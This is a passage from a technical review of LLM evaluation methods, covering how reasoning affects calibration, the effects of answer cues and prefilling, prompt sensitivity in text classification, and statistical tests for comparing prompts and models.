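| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% / 52.1% | 0.525 / 0.241 | 0.436 / 0.478 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1% / 46.0% | 0.450 / 0.123 | 0.107 / 0.434 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% / 70.4% | 0.432 / 0.219 | 0.345 / 0.684 |

Token confidence became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all four datasets, including the two where accuracy rose. Agreement became better at this on three datasets and much worse on the pet-breed dataset, where reasoning helps little.

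Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for models that reason, and the table supports this. But reasoning with agreement has a clear advantage over a direct answer with token confidence only in mathematics. On the knowledge and expert questions, token confidence ranked direct answers slightly better (0.525 and 0.450) than agreement ranked answers given after reasoning (0.478 and 0.434).

To test whether the reasoning gives the answer away, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA replies that mentioned the final answer in the reasoning. They masked each mention and had the model recompute the probability of the same answer. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers never changed, so a change in accuracy can't explain the increase. The results were harder to interpret on mathematics, where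 masking random tokens also did damage, perhaps because it broke the calculations.

Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length did not cause the rise in confidence. Confidence rose by about the same amount on average for right and wrong answers. But the order of answers by confidence changed, so confidence must have risen more for some than for others. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so answers with low confidence probably caught up with the rest until little difference remained.

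*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports similar crowding in text models. Many instruct models, though not the Mistral ones, put nearly all their probability on one label, so their confidence hardly varied between questions. Token ECE was higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, but these are different benchmarks, so the result can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

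### A prediction about agreement

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why reasoning can break calibration even when evaluators measure confidence by agreement among sampled answers. The argument starts with how base models learn. Suppose that on certain questions a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should make that correction.

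However, the model has to begin the correction with its first token, which it can do only if it can predict from the question alone how often it will end up at each answer. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?", but on a hard mathematics problem, the model reasons because the answer isn't available at the start. The theory therefore predicts calibration for short answers from base models, but makes no prediction for reasoning or for instruct models trained by reinforcement learning.

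Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and reply style, with 50 sampled replies per question. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. With reasoning, they became poorly calibrated on the two mathematics datasets and, unexpectedly, were underconfident. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of problems.

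The underconfidence comes partly from how the study defines accuracy. Confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer, and accuracy is how often that answer is right. If seven replies in ten agree and the majority answer is nearly always right, confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is close to 1. A single reply picked at random would be right only about 70% of the time, so 0.70 is far too low for the majority answer but about right, on average, for one reply. An evaluator who samples ten replies but reports the accuracy of one has to say whether the confidence describes the majority answer or the single reply.

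This is consistent with the image results. Agreement can have a better PRR and still be too low everywhere, because PRR measures only how well the scores rank the answers.

### Stated confidence

Studies of verbal confidence disagree most clearly. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruct models built on the same base models. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure. On a trivia dataset, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although their accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 71.8%). The instruct model placed its confidence in the 85% or 95% bin for more than 80% of questions, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

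Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On a second set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its instruct counterpart, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 vs. 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643).

The reasoning and instruct models received the same prompt, which told them to reason step by step about the answer and then about their confidence. The study therefore compares two kinds of reasoning and doesn't test reasoning against direct answers. Yoon and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better calibration to a slower style that includes trying alternatives and backtracking. Removing these steps from the reasoning made calibration worse. They also stopped the models at successive points and asked for their confidence. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated, while the instruct models showed no significant trend and sometimes got worse.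 This suggests that adding "think step by step" to an instruct model's prompt may not improve its calibration. Instruct models did improve when the prompt included examples of the slower style.

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning, from low to high. With more reasoning, accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. More reasoning improved calibration on average across all datasets, although the study's summary emphasises growing overconfidence.

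Part of that emphasis comes from a separate test on questions that the models got wrong at every level, where ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, so any increase in confidence raises it. The same increase on questions that the models always got right would have lowered ECE. The test shows that reasoning can raise confidence in wrong answers, but it can't show that calibration gets worse overall.

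*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that a larger reasoning budget can cause overconfidence. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four different instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to a request to try several approaches and check the work. The table also includes mean confidence, calculated from the paper's other figures.

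| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The ECE column can't be right if it describes the same replies, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others when calculating the overall gap, but not when calculating ECE.

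An ECE of 0.044 is impossible with a gap of 0.493. Overconfidence, as measured by the gap, halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, which is evidence against the paper's title. Nearly all the change came from accuracy, as stated confidence stayed above 0.95. Even this trend is uncertain, because only 42% of the replies in the study were usable and that share may have differed between instructions.

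### Why the results differ

The studies measured confidence in different ways. Token confidence in the final answer becomes less reliable because the reasoning has already named that answer. Agreement and stated confidence don't depend on the final token in this way, and in the image study neither rose systematically with reasoning.

Whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence depends largely on whether it makes the model more accurate, as it did on GPQA. A model that is nearly always highly confident looks better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises. Across benchmarks, Mei and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE in all four of their models, weakest in Claude at -0.69. GLM-Z1 shows that something else can matter too, and a good candidate is the tendency to reconsider an answer. An instruct model may have only a weak tendency to do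 this, and a reasoning model that has already reconsidered its answer may gain little from reasoning further.

The studies also used different baselines. Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning, and Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Their results are all consistent with calibration improving over the first few hundred tokens and deteriorating later.

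Another difference is when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it gave is right. Comparisons between prompts shouldn't mix the two measures.

### Comparing calibration with and without reasoning

None of these studies measured token confidence, agreement and stated confidence together on text questions, with and without the request for step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator can do so with the reference and step-by-step templates from the seven-template set. Sampling ten replies per question under each template gives 10,000 replies for 500 questions. The evaluator then uses agreement as the main confidence measure under both templates and reports the accuracy of the vote alongside that of a single reply.

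To measure stated confidence, the evaluator should use the same follow-up request after direct and step-by-step answers. The evaluator can then repeat the request for the step-by-step answers with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the question and the chosen letter in the prompt. The answer is the same in both versions, so any difference in confidence comes from the presence of the reasoning. If the reasoning raises confidence as much for wrong answers as for right ones, it has made the model more confident without making its confidence a better guide to which answers are correct.

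## Replacing the instruction with "The answer is:"

"The answer is:" is the start of a sentence, and a base model finishes it. After a question with lettered options, a letter is a natural continuation, but after a film review alone, "yes, go and see it" would be just as natural as "positive".

An instruct model usually receives the cue at the end of the user's turn, so it starts a new message instead of continuing the sentence. It has to infer what the user wants, and it may reply with a letter, an explanation or a clarifying question. How easily it can infer the task depends on the input before the cue.

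| Input before the cue | Is the task clear? | Are the allowed answers clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Question with lettered options | Yes | Yes, though the reply could be the letter or the option's text |
| Question without options | Yes | No |
| Two sentences, as in MNLI | No | No |
| One film review, as in SST-2 | No | No |

### A cue in the user's turn or in the model's reply

An evaluator can also prefill the cue, which means putting it at the start of the model's own reply so that the model has to continue from it. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an answer cue in both positions, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

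Adding "The answer is:" to the end of the user's message had almost no effect on accuracy. Across three Qwen3 models and six benchmarks, the largest change was 1.3 percentage points. The cue also didn't make the models answer immediately. Qwen3-235B gave only the answer on 32.3% of MMLU questions without the cue and on 7.3% with it. All these prompts also asked for the final answer in a LaTeX box, so the test measures the effect of adding a cue, not of removing an instruction.

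Prefilling the reply with "The answer is" and an opened box lowered accuracy sharply. The table shows averages for the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Type of question | No cue | Cue prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 32.8% |

Part of the loss comes from removing the chance to reason before answering. Qwen3-32B is the clearest example, because with the prefilled cue it gave only an answer on 99% of the multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 68.1%, close to the 69.2% it averaged on the same two benchmarks when told to answer without reasoning. It averaged 75.9% with neither the cue nor that instruction.

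Scoring may explain some of the rest. Lei and colleagues marked only the first boxed answer, even if the model corrected itself later, and they counted an empty or unclosed box as wrong. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote "B" but never closed the box.

### Prefilling when the scorer reads the first token

Prefilling can raise accuracy if scoring uses only the first token. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) took the most probable option label at the start of the reply as the model's answer, first without a prefill and then after prefilling the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

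Replacing the instruction with "The answer is:" raised average accuracy over 14 benchmarks for all eight instruct models. The gains ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy fell in seven of the 112 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on a set of moral decisions, where Gemma-7B went from 77.5% to 64.3%.

The two studies are compatible. In the experiment by Cappelletti and colleagues, the model couldn't reason before answering in either condition, so prefilling didn't remove any reasoning. It only moved the scored position to where a label belongs. Prefilling raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%. Phi-4's share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so prefilling doesn't guarantee that a model will begin with a label.

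Adding an instruction to the prompt improved accuracy less reliably than prefilling did. Adding "Please answer only with" and a list of the options raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% it reached with prefilling. But the same instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it to 66.0%.

Prefilling also reduced calibration error in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. Cappelletti and colleagues measured this with adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it fell from 0.206 to 0.129. Higher accuracy probably explains part of the improvement, but not the result for Qwen-2-7B, whose MMLU accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.1% while its calibration error fell from 0.246 to 0.213. The Brier score improved in 14 of the 16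 combinations and got slightly worse in the other two.

### Prompts that leave the task unclear

The first version of *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, from February 2026, compares ten minimal prompts, which omit the instruction, with ten instruction prompts on each of three datasets. It uses three LLaMA models, each in base and instruct form. For SST-2, a minimal prompt is the review followed by a phrase such as "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and lists "negative" and "positive" as the only options.

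The researchers scored each prompt both by label comparison and by searching up to 50 tokens of generated text for a label. The search accepted an answer only if exactly one label appeared. The table shows the mean accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct without its chat template, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

| Dataset | Label comparison, minimal | Label comparison, instruction | Generated text, minimal | Generated text, instruction |
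|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.8% (4.0) | 93.1% (0.5) | 14.2% (15.4) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| AG News | 71.1% (5.0) | 70.4% (3.7) | 8.6% (4.2) | 68.0% (5.2) |
| MMLU | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) | 39.2% (16.5) | 52.4% (10.7) |

On SST-2, the model scores 14.2% with text search and 84.8% with label comparison on the same prompts. The lower score doesn't mean that the model misread the reviews. "Great" completes "All in all, the film was" better than "positive" does, but the text search doesn't count it as "positive".

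In the study's SST-2 results, comparing the probabilities of the two labels after the minimal prompts gave the right answer far more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even though their combined probability averaged only about 0.012. This contradicts the study's argument that label comparison is unreliable after minimal prompts because the labels' probabilities are so low that the choice between them is more or less random.

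Low label probability is still a useful warning sign of low accuracy. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and format, prompts with above-average label probability were, as a group, more accurate than those below average.

This split helps explain the large variation on MMLU, which is surprising because the lettered options should make the task clear. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the minimal prompts with high label probability averaged 52.72% and those with low probability 22.43%, about the level of guessing. The overall mean was 43.63%, so there must have been seven of the first kind and three of the second:

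$$0.7\times52.72+0.3\times22.43=43.63.$$

The difference between the two groups contributes $0.7\times0.3\times(52.72-22.43)^2\approx193$ to the variance across prompts. The total variance is $14.39^2\approx207$, so those three prompts account for about 93% of it.

Three of the ten minimal multiple-choice templates printed in the current version end after the options, with no closing cue such as "Answer:". These are probably the three that failed, but the averages don't show which ones did. The other seven averaged only about four points less than the instruction prompts (57.0%), and two of those seven still ask the model to answer the question. So on lettered questions, leaving out the cue may lower accuracy much more than leaving out the instruction.

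### How much solved examples help

Adding two solved examples per class removed most of the variation in LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct's accuracy. With minimal prompts and label comparison, accuracy rose to 95.1% on SST-2, 66.7% on MMLU and 89.2% on AG News. The standard deviations fell to 0.4, 2.4 and 0.8 points. The examples help by showing which labels to use.

Replacing the instruction with "The answer is:" didn't work for every model. LLaMA-3.2-3B Instruct's accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 83.4% to 56.3%, and its standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 12.7 points. Label bias from the examples is a possible cause.

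The first version's results for instruction prompts look wrong. On SST-2, the base LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the two labels average probabilities of 0.228 and 0.298 without examples, and 0.228 and 0.299 with them. Its accuracy and standard deviation also hardly changed, and the same happened on AG News and with the other models. Adding four labeled reviews would normally shift these probabilities noticeably, so the examples were probably never added to the instruction prompts for these two datasets. The evidence that examples reduce sensitivity therefore comes mainly from minimal prompts.

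### What the model represents internally

The researchers tested whether the models solve the task internally even when their output fails. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct label from that layer's activations.

The two versions of the study reach different conclusions.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 datasets, 3 models in base and instruct form | 7 datasets, 5 models in base and instruct form |
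| Probe | Linear (ridge regression) | Non-linear (support vector machine) |
| Last layers | Accuracy falls to about chance | The fall disappears |
| Effect of minimal prompts | Marginal inside the model, with problems emerging in the last layers | Minimal prompts do affect internal representations, especially on multiple-choice questions |

The first probe probably failed because of how the researchers fitted it. They changed the probe because they suspected that the later layers represent the labels non-linearly, but that can't be the whole explanation. A LLaMA model scores each possible next token with a linear function of its last layer's activations, after a rescaling that doesn't affect which of two labels scores higher. With instruction prompts, comparing these scores gave the base LLaMA-3.1-8B an accuracy of 85.4% on SST-2, so a linear rule at least that accurate exists in the last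 layer.

The researchers trained the probes on labelled reviews, so a probe can learn to detect sentiment from activations that would contain it whatever the prompt. A probe can therefore succeed even if the model hasn't understood the request. But on a multiple-choice question, the activations contain the correct letter only if the model has worked out the answer, which may be why minimal prompts had a larger effect on those questions.

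### How much reported sensitivity comes from unclear prompts

According to the study, many papers on prompt sensitivity used minimal prompts, including Sclar and colleagues' work on formatting and Zhao and colleagues' work on label bias. Some of the instability these papers reported may therefore have come from prompts that left the task unclear. The SST-2 and MMLU results for LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct support this, because the standard deviation in label comparison fell below one point once the prompts stated the task and the labels.

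But a clear instruction doesn't always help. On AG News, LLaMA-3.2-3B Instruct averaged 62.9% with minimal prompts and 50.8% with instruction prompts, and its standard deviation rose from 9.4 to 13.4 points. Mizrahi and colleagues also found large differences between prompts that all stated the task. Unclear prompts are one of several causes of sensitivity.

### Instruction tuning and the chat template

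The effect of the bare cue can also depend on the model's training or the markers around the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these two factors by also testing the base versions of their six models on MMLU. The averages below come from their results for each model.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruct model, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
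| Instruct model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131 (reported as 13.1%), more than tripling average ECE. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. Both steps raised ECE in all six models, but tuning accounted for about five-sixths of the total increase.

The chat template has a less consistent effect when evaluators ask about confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used three methods: a percentage, a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and the probability of the word "true" when the model judges an answer. Instruction tuning raised ECE in all 18 combinations of model and method. The chat template raised it in 12 and lowered it in six.

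The template's effect on accuracy also varies across studies. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, whether it raised or lowered accuracy depended on how answers were scored. With instruction prompts on MMLU, the template lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct's accuracy from 68.9% to 63.5% when answers were scored by label comparison, but raised it from 52.4% to 67.2% when they were scored from generated text.

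The position of the cue may explain part of this disagreement. In the chat condition, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so a label could follow immediately. If the cue stays in the user's turn, chat markers separate it from the scored token, and the model may begin its reply with something other than a label.

With the chat template, label comparison gave LLaMA-2-13B an accuracy of 49.1% on SST-2 under all 20 prompts, but the model's generated text was right 77.7% of the time on average with instruction prompts. An evaluator who looked only at variation would mistake the identical label-comparison scores for perfect robustness.

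A model's confidence in an answer supplied by the evaluator also depends on which chat turn contains it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident the model was in it. When the option appeared as the model's own reply, average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher, depending on the method, and ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 higher. The wording also differed slightly, with the percentage request referring to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Evaluators who hold an answer fixed across prompts should keep it in the same turn.

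### Adding only the label list

The minimal and instruction prompts for SST-2 differ in both the instruction and the list of labels, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In the audit, Mistral-7B's minimum of 78% on SST-2 already suggested that the bare-cue prompt listed the labels. The same calculation for all five primary models gives minimums of 75% to 88% on SST-2 and 62% to 88% on AG News.

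These minimums are far above the 14.2% and 8.6% that LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct scored on generated text after minimal prompts. The models and scorers differ, but a gap this large makes it very likely that Karmakar and Chatterjee included a list of labels in the prompt. If so, they removed the instruction but left most of the information about the task.

A direct test needs four prompts, all ending with "The answer is:". The first has only the review, the second adds "Options: negative, positive." to the review, the third instead adds an instruction to classify the sentiment, and the fourth adds both. Here is an invented result, with accuracy measured from generated text.

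| | No label list | Label list |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 12% | 88% |
| Instruction | 74% | 91% |

The label list alone raises accuracy by 76 points, and adding the instruction raises it by only three more. Comparing just the first and last prompts would therefore make the instruction look responsible for a 79-point gain that comes mostly from the labels.

The evaluator should also score the replies by label comparison. If accuracy without the list is low in generated text but high in label comparison, the model can tell the two kinds of review apart but doesn't use the expected words. If accuracy is low in both, the model may not have recognised the task. Running half the reviews with the labels in the opposite order also helps, because a model may favour whichever label comes last.

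## Separating prompt effects from noise and comparing models

Two prompts will almost never produce exactly the same score, even if neither is better. A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions an evaluator could ask, and a different sample could favour the other prompt. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Testing one change on the same questions

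Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions under prompts A and B, with these invented results.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong under A | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy is 0.80 under A and 0.74 under B. The 410 questions with the same result under both prompts add nothing to the difference. With $b$ questions right only under A, $c$ right only under B and $n$ in total, the difference and its standard error are

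$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.06, \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-d^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.18-0.0036}{500}}\approx0.019.$$

The 95% interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.023 to 0.097. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of questions and get a larger standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.74\times0.26}{500}}\approx0.027.$$

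Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing reduces noise because questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. Subtracting the results question by question therefore cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

McNemar's test uses only the 90 questions whose result changed. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to favour A as B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30, called the p-value, would then be about 0.002.

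The same reasoning shows how many questions a comparison needs. If 10% of results change between two prompts, 500 questions give about an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference as reliably takes nearly 2,000.

Testing many prompt changes produces false alarms. Comparing four prompts with a baseline on five models and five datasets takes 100 tests, and about five would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance if no prompt had any effect. Hanna and Feng used Holm's correction for the 36 comparisons they made on each benchmark. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the next to be below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. The 60-to-30 split would fail this test even if its p-value were the smallest of the 36.

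A large p-value doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent, because there may be too few questions to detect a difference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One was minimal, one prescribed a method of reasoning, and one asked for only a letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Ku then tested whether the differences were within two percentage points of zero. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons, but two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed none. Their accuracy was around 60%, so their answers probably switched between right and wrong across prompts on many more questions, which makes the confidence interval for the difference too wide to fit within two points of zero.

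With enough questions, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) replaced words with synonyms throughout its 15,858-question version of MMLU. Llama-3.2-1B lost only 0.9 points, but the p-value was below 0.001. Evaluators should report the size of the difference and its interval as well as the p-value.

### The paired bootstrap

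ECE and AUROC have no standard error as simple as the one for accuracy. The paired bootstrap works for all three:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 tested, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the measure under both prompts on this set of questions, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of the 95% interval.

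Each question has to keep its results under both prompts, or the pairing is lost.

For accuracy, the bootstrap is unreliable when few results change. Suppose five of 500 questions are right only under A and none only under B. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of $2\times(1/2)^5$, or 0.063. A bootstrap sample shows no advantage for A only if it misses all five questions, which has a probability of $0.99^{500}$, or 0.0066. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.013, which overstates the evidence from five changed results. *Lost in the Request* (2026) uses the exact test for this reason. Fewer than ten results changed in 20 of its 114 comparisons on a set of questions about emails.

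The exact test is slightly too cautious. In simulations, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found it about three percentage points less likely than the bootstrap to detect a real difference. That loss of power is acceptable when few results change.

Noise biases ECE upward. A perfectly calibrated model with 50 answers in each of ten bins would still have a measured ECE of about 0.04, because accuracy in each bin differs from confidence by chance. If one prompt spreads confidence over ten bins and another puts nearly all answers in one, the bias differs between the two prompts. The evaluator can estimate it by simulating answers that are each correct with probability equal to the model's confidence.

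### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval covers only variation in what the evaluator resamples. Karmakar and Chatterjee resampled questions 1,000 times for each comparison of accuracy. They state that their intervals don't show how the results would vary with other models, datasets or requests for confidence. The intervals also don't show how the results would vary with other task templates. Mistral-7B's drop of 0.450 on SST-2 has an interval from 0.405 to 0.497, but that interval applies only to the templates tested, on similar reviews. A differently worded template with the instruction in the same place could give a result far outside it.

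Romanou and colleagues resampled their six multiple-choice benchmarks instead. GPT-5's largest average loss from paraphrased questions was 5.66 points, with an interval from 0.69 to 12.35. The interval is wide because the loss varied greatly between benchmarks, and six benchmarks provide little evidence about the loss on another.

If an evaluator tests five paraphrases of each of 100 questions, the 500 results aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases. If all five paraphrases of a question always had the same result, treating the 500 results as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2.

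More questions don't reduce the uncertainty from having tested only one wording. If accuracy varies between wordings with standard deviation $\tau$, and an evaluator tests $m$ randomly chosen wordings on the same $n$ questions, the standard error of mean accuracy $a$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The formula slightly overstates the second term, because averaging over wordings also removes some noise. With one wording, $\tau=0.02$ and an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.027 for 500 questions and still 0.020 for 50,000. An evaluator who counted only the variation between questions would report 0.002 for the larger set.

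In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that, in two applications where a model judges text, standard errors that ignored factors such as the judge's prompt and the choice of judge were 53% to 70% too small.

### Noise from repeated answers

Many models choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was larger than data noise in most paired comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest difference detectable in a typical comparison from 11 percentage points to between two and four.

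The simplest control is to run the baseline prompt twice. If 40 of 500 results change between identical runs and 90 change between prompts A and B, much of the instability is run-to-run noise. Averaging several answers per question under each prompt then gives a clearer comparison.

Greedy decoding removes nearly all prediction noise, but it can exaggerate small effects. Suppose a prompt lowers the probability of the right answer on a true-or-false question from 0.51 to 0.49. Expected accuracy on that question falls by 0.02 with random sampling, but from 1 to 0 with greedy decoding. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

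### Spread and its faults

With more than two prompts, evaluators often report the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The spread is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of prompts even if they are all equally good. The table shows the average spread that chance alone would produce with a true accuracy of 0.80 and 500 questions per prompt. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between different prompts' results on the same questions, about what it was in the example with prompts A and B.

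| Number of equal prompts | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.047 |

A spread over ten prompts therefore isn't comparable with one over four. A better way to test whether prompts differ is to shuffle each question's results among the prompts at random, recompute the spread, and repeat thousands of times. If few of the shuffled spreads are as large as the real one, the prompts probably differ. A bootstrap interval for the spread is less useful because a spread can't be negative, so the interval will nearly always lie above zero, even when the prompts don't differ.

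The spread also depends only on the best and worst prompts. Accuracies of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50 have the same spread as 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, but the first set suggests that one prompt is broken, while the second suggests that the model is more generally sensitive to phrasing. Reporting all four accuracies makes this difference visible.

A low spread can come from a useless model, such as one that gives every review the same label, so evaluators should report the spread alongside mean accuracy and the share of each label in the model's answers.

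### Spread and model size in the 2026 audit

Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the spread for ten instruct models over four prompts, leaving out the step-by-step or changed-format variant.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AG News | SST-2 | MNLI | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0.202 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.176 |
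| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 0.456 | 0.398 | 0.008 | 0.110 | 0.056 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 0.610 | 0.028 | 0.402 | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 0.536 | 0.270 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.098 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.374 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.106 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 0.494 | 0.456 | 0.254 | 0.156 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0 | 0.754 | 0.916 | 0.538 | 0.260 | 0.568 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 0.374 | 0.500 | 0.254 | 0.014 | 0.104 |
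| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 0.236 | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.048 |

Most of the spreads are far too large to be due to chance. The exceptions include Mistral-7B's spread of 0.014 on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was only about 0.275. SmolLM2's spread of 0.008 on MNLI looks suspiciously small next to its 0.398 on SST-2 and 0.456 on AG News. It may have given nearly every pair of sentences the same label, and counting its predicted labels would show whether it did.

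Robustness on one dataset doesn't predict robustness on another. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that both Qwen models are among the most stable on SST-2, but the smaller one has the second-largest spread on both MNLI and AG News.

They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between model size and spread, which would be negative if larger models had smaller spreads. The last column of the next table shows the correlation without DeepSeek-R1-7B, calculated from the spreads above.

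| Dataset | Correlation, ten models | p-value | Correlation without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.261 | 0.466 | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 0.474 | 0.166 | 0.38 |
| AG News | -0.244 | 0.497 | -0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.015 | 0.967 | -0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.304 | 0.393 | 0.21 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that parameter count is a poor guide to robustness between one and eight billion parameters. That holds for choosing among these ten models, but ten are too few to show that size has no effect. With a sample this small, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant. The SST-2 correlation of 0.261 is compatible with true values from roughly -0.44 to 0.77. If the true correlation were -0.5, a study of ten models would detect it only about 30% of the time, and nearly 30 models would be needed to detect it 80% of the time.

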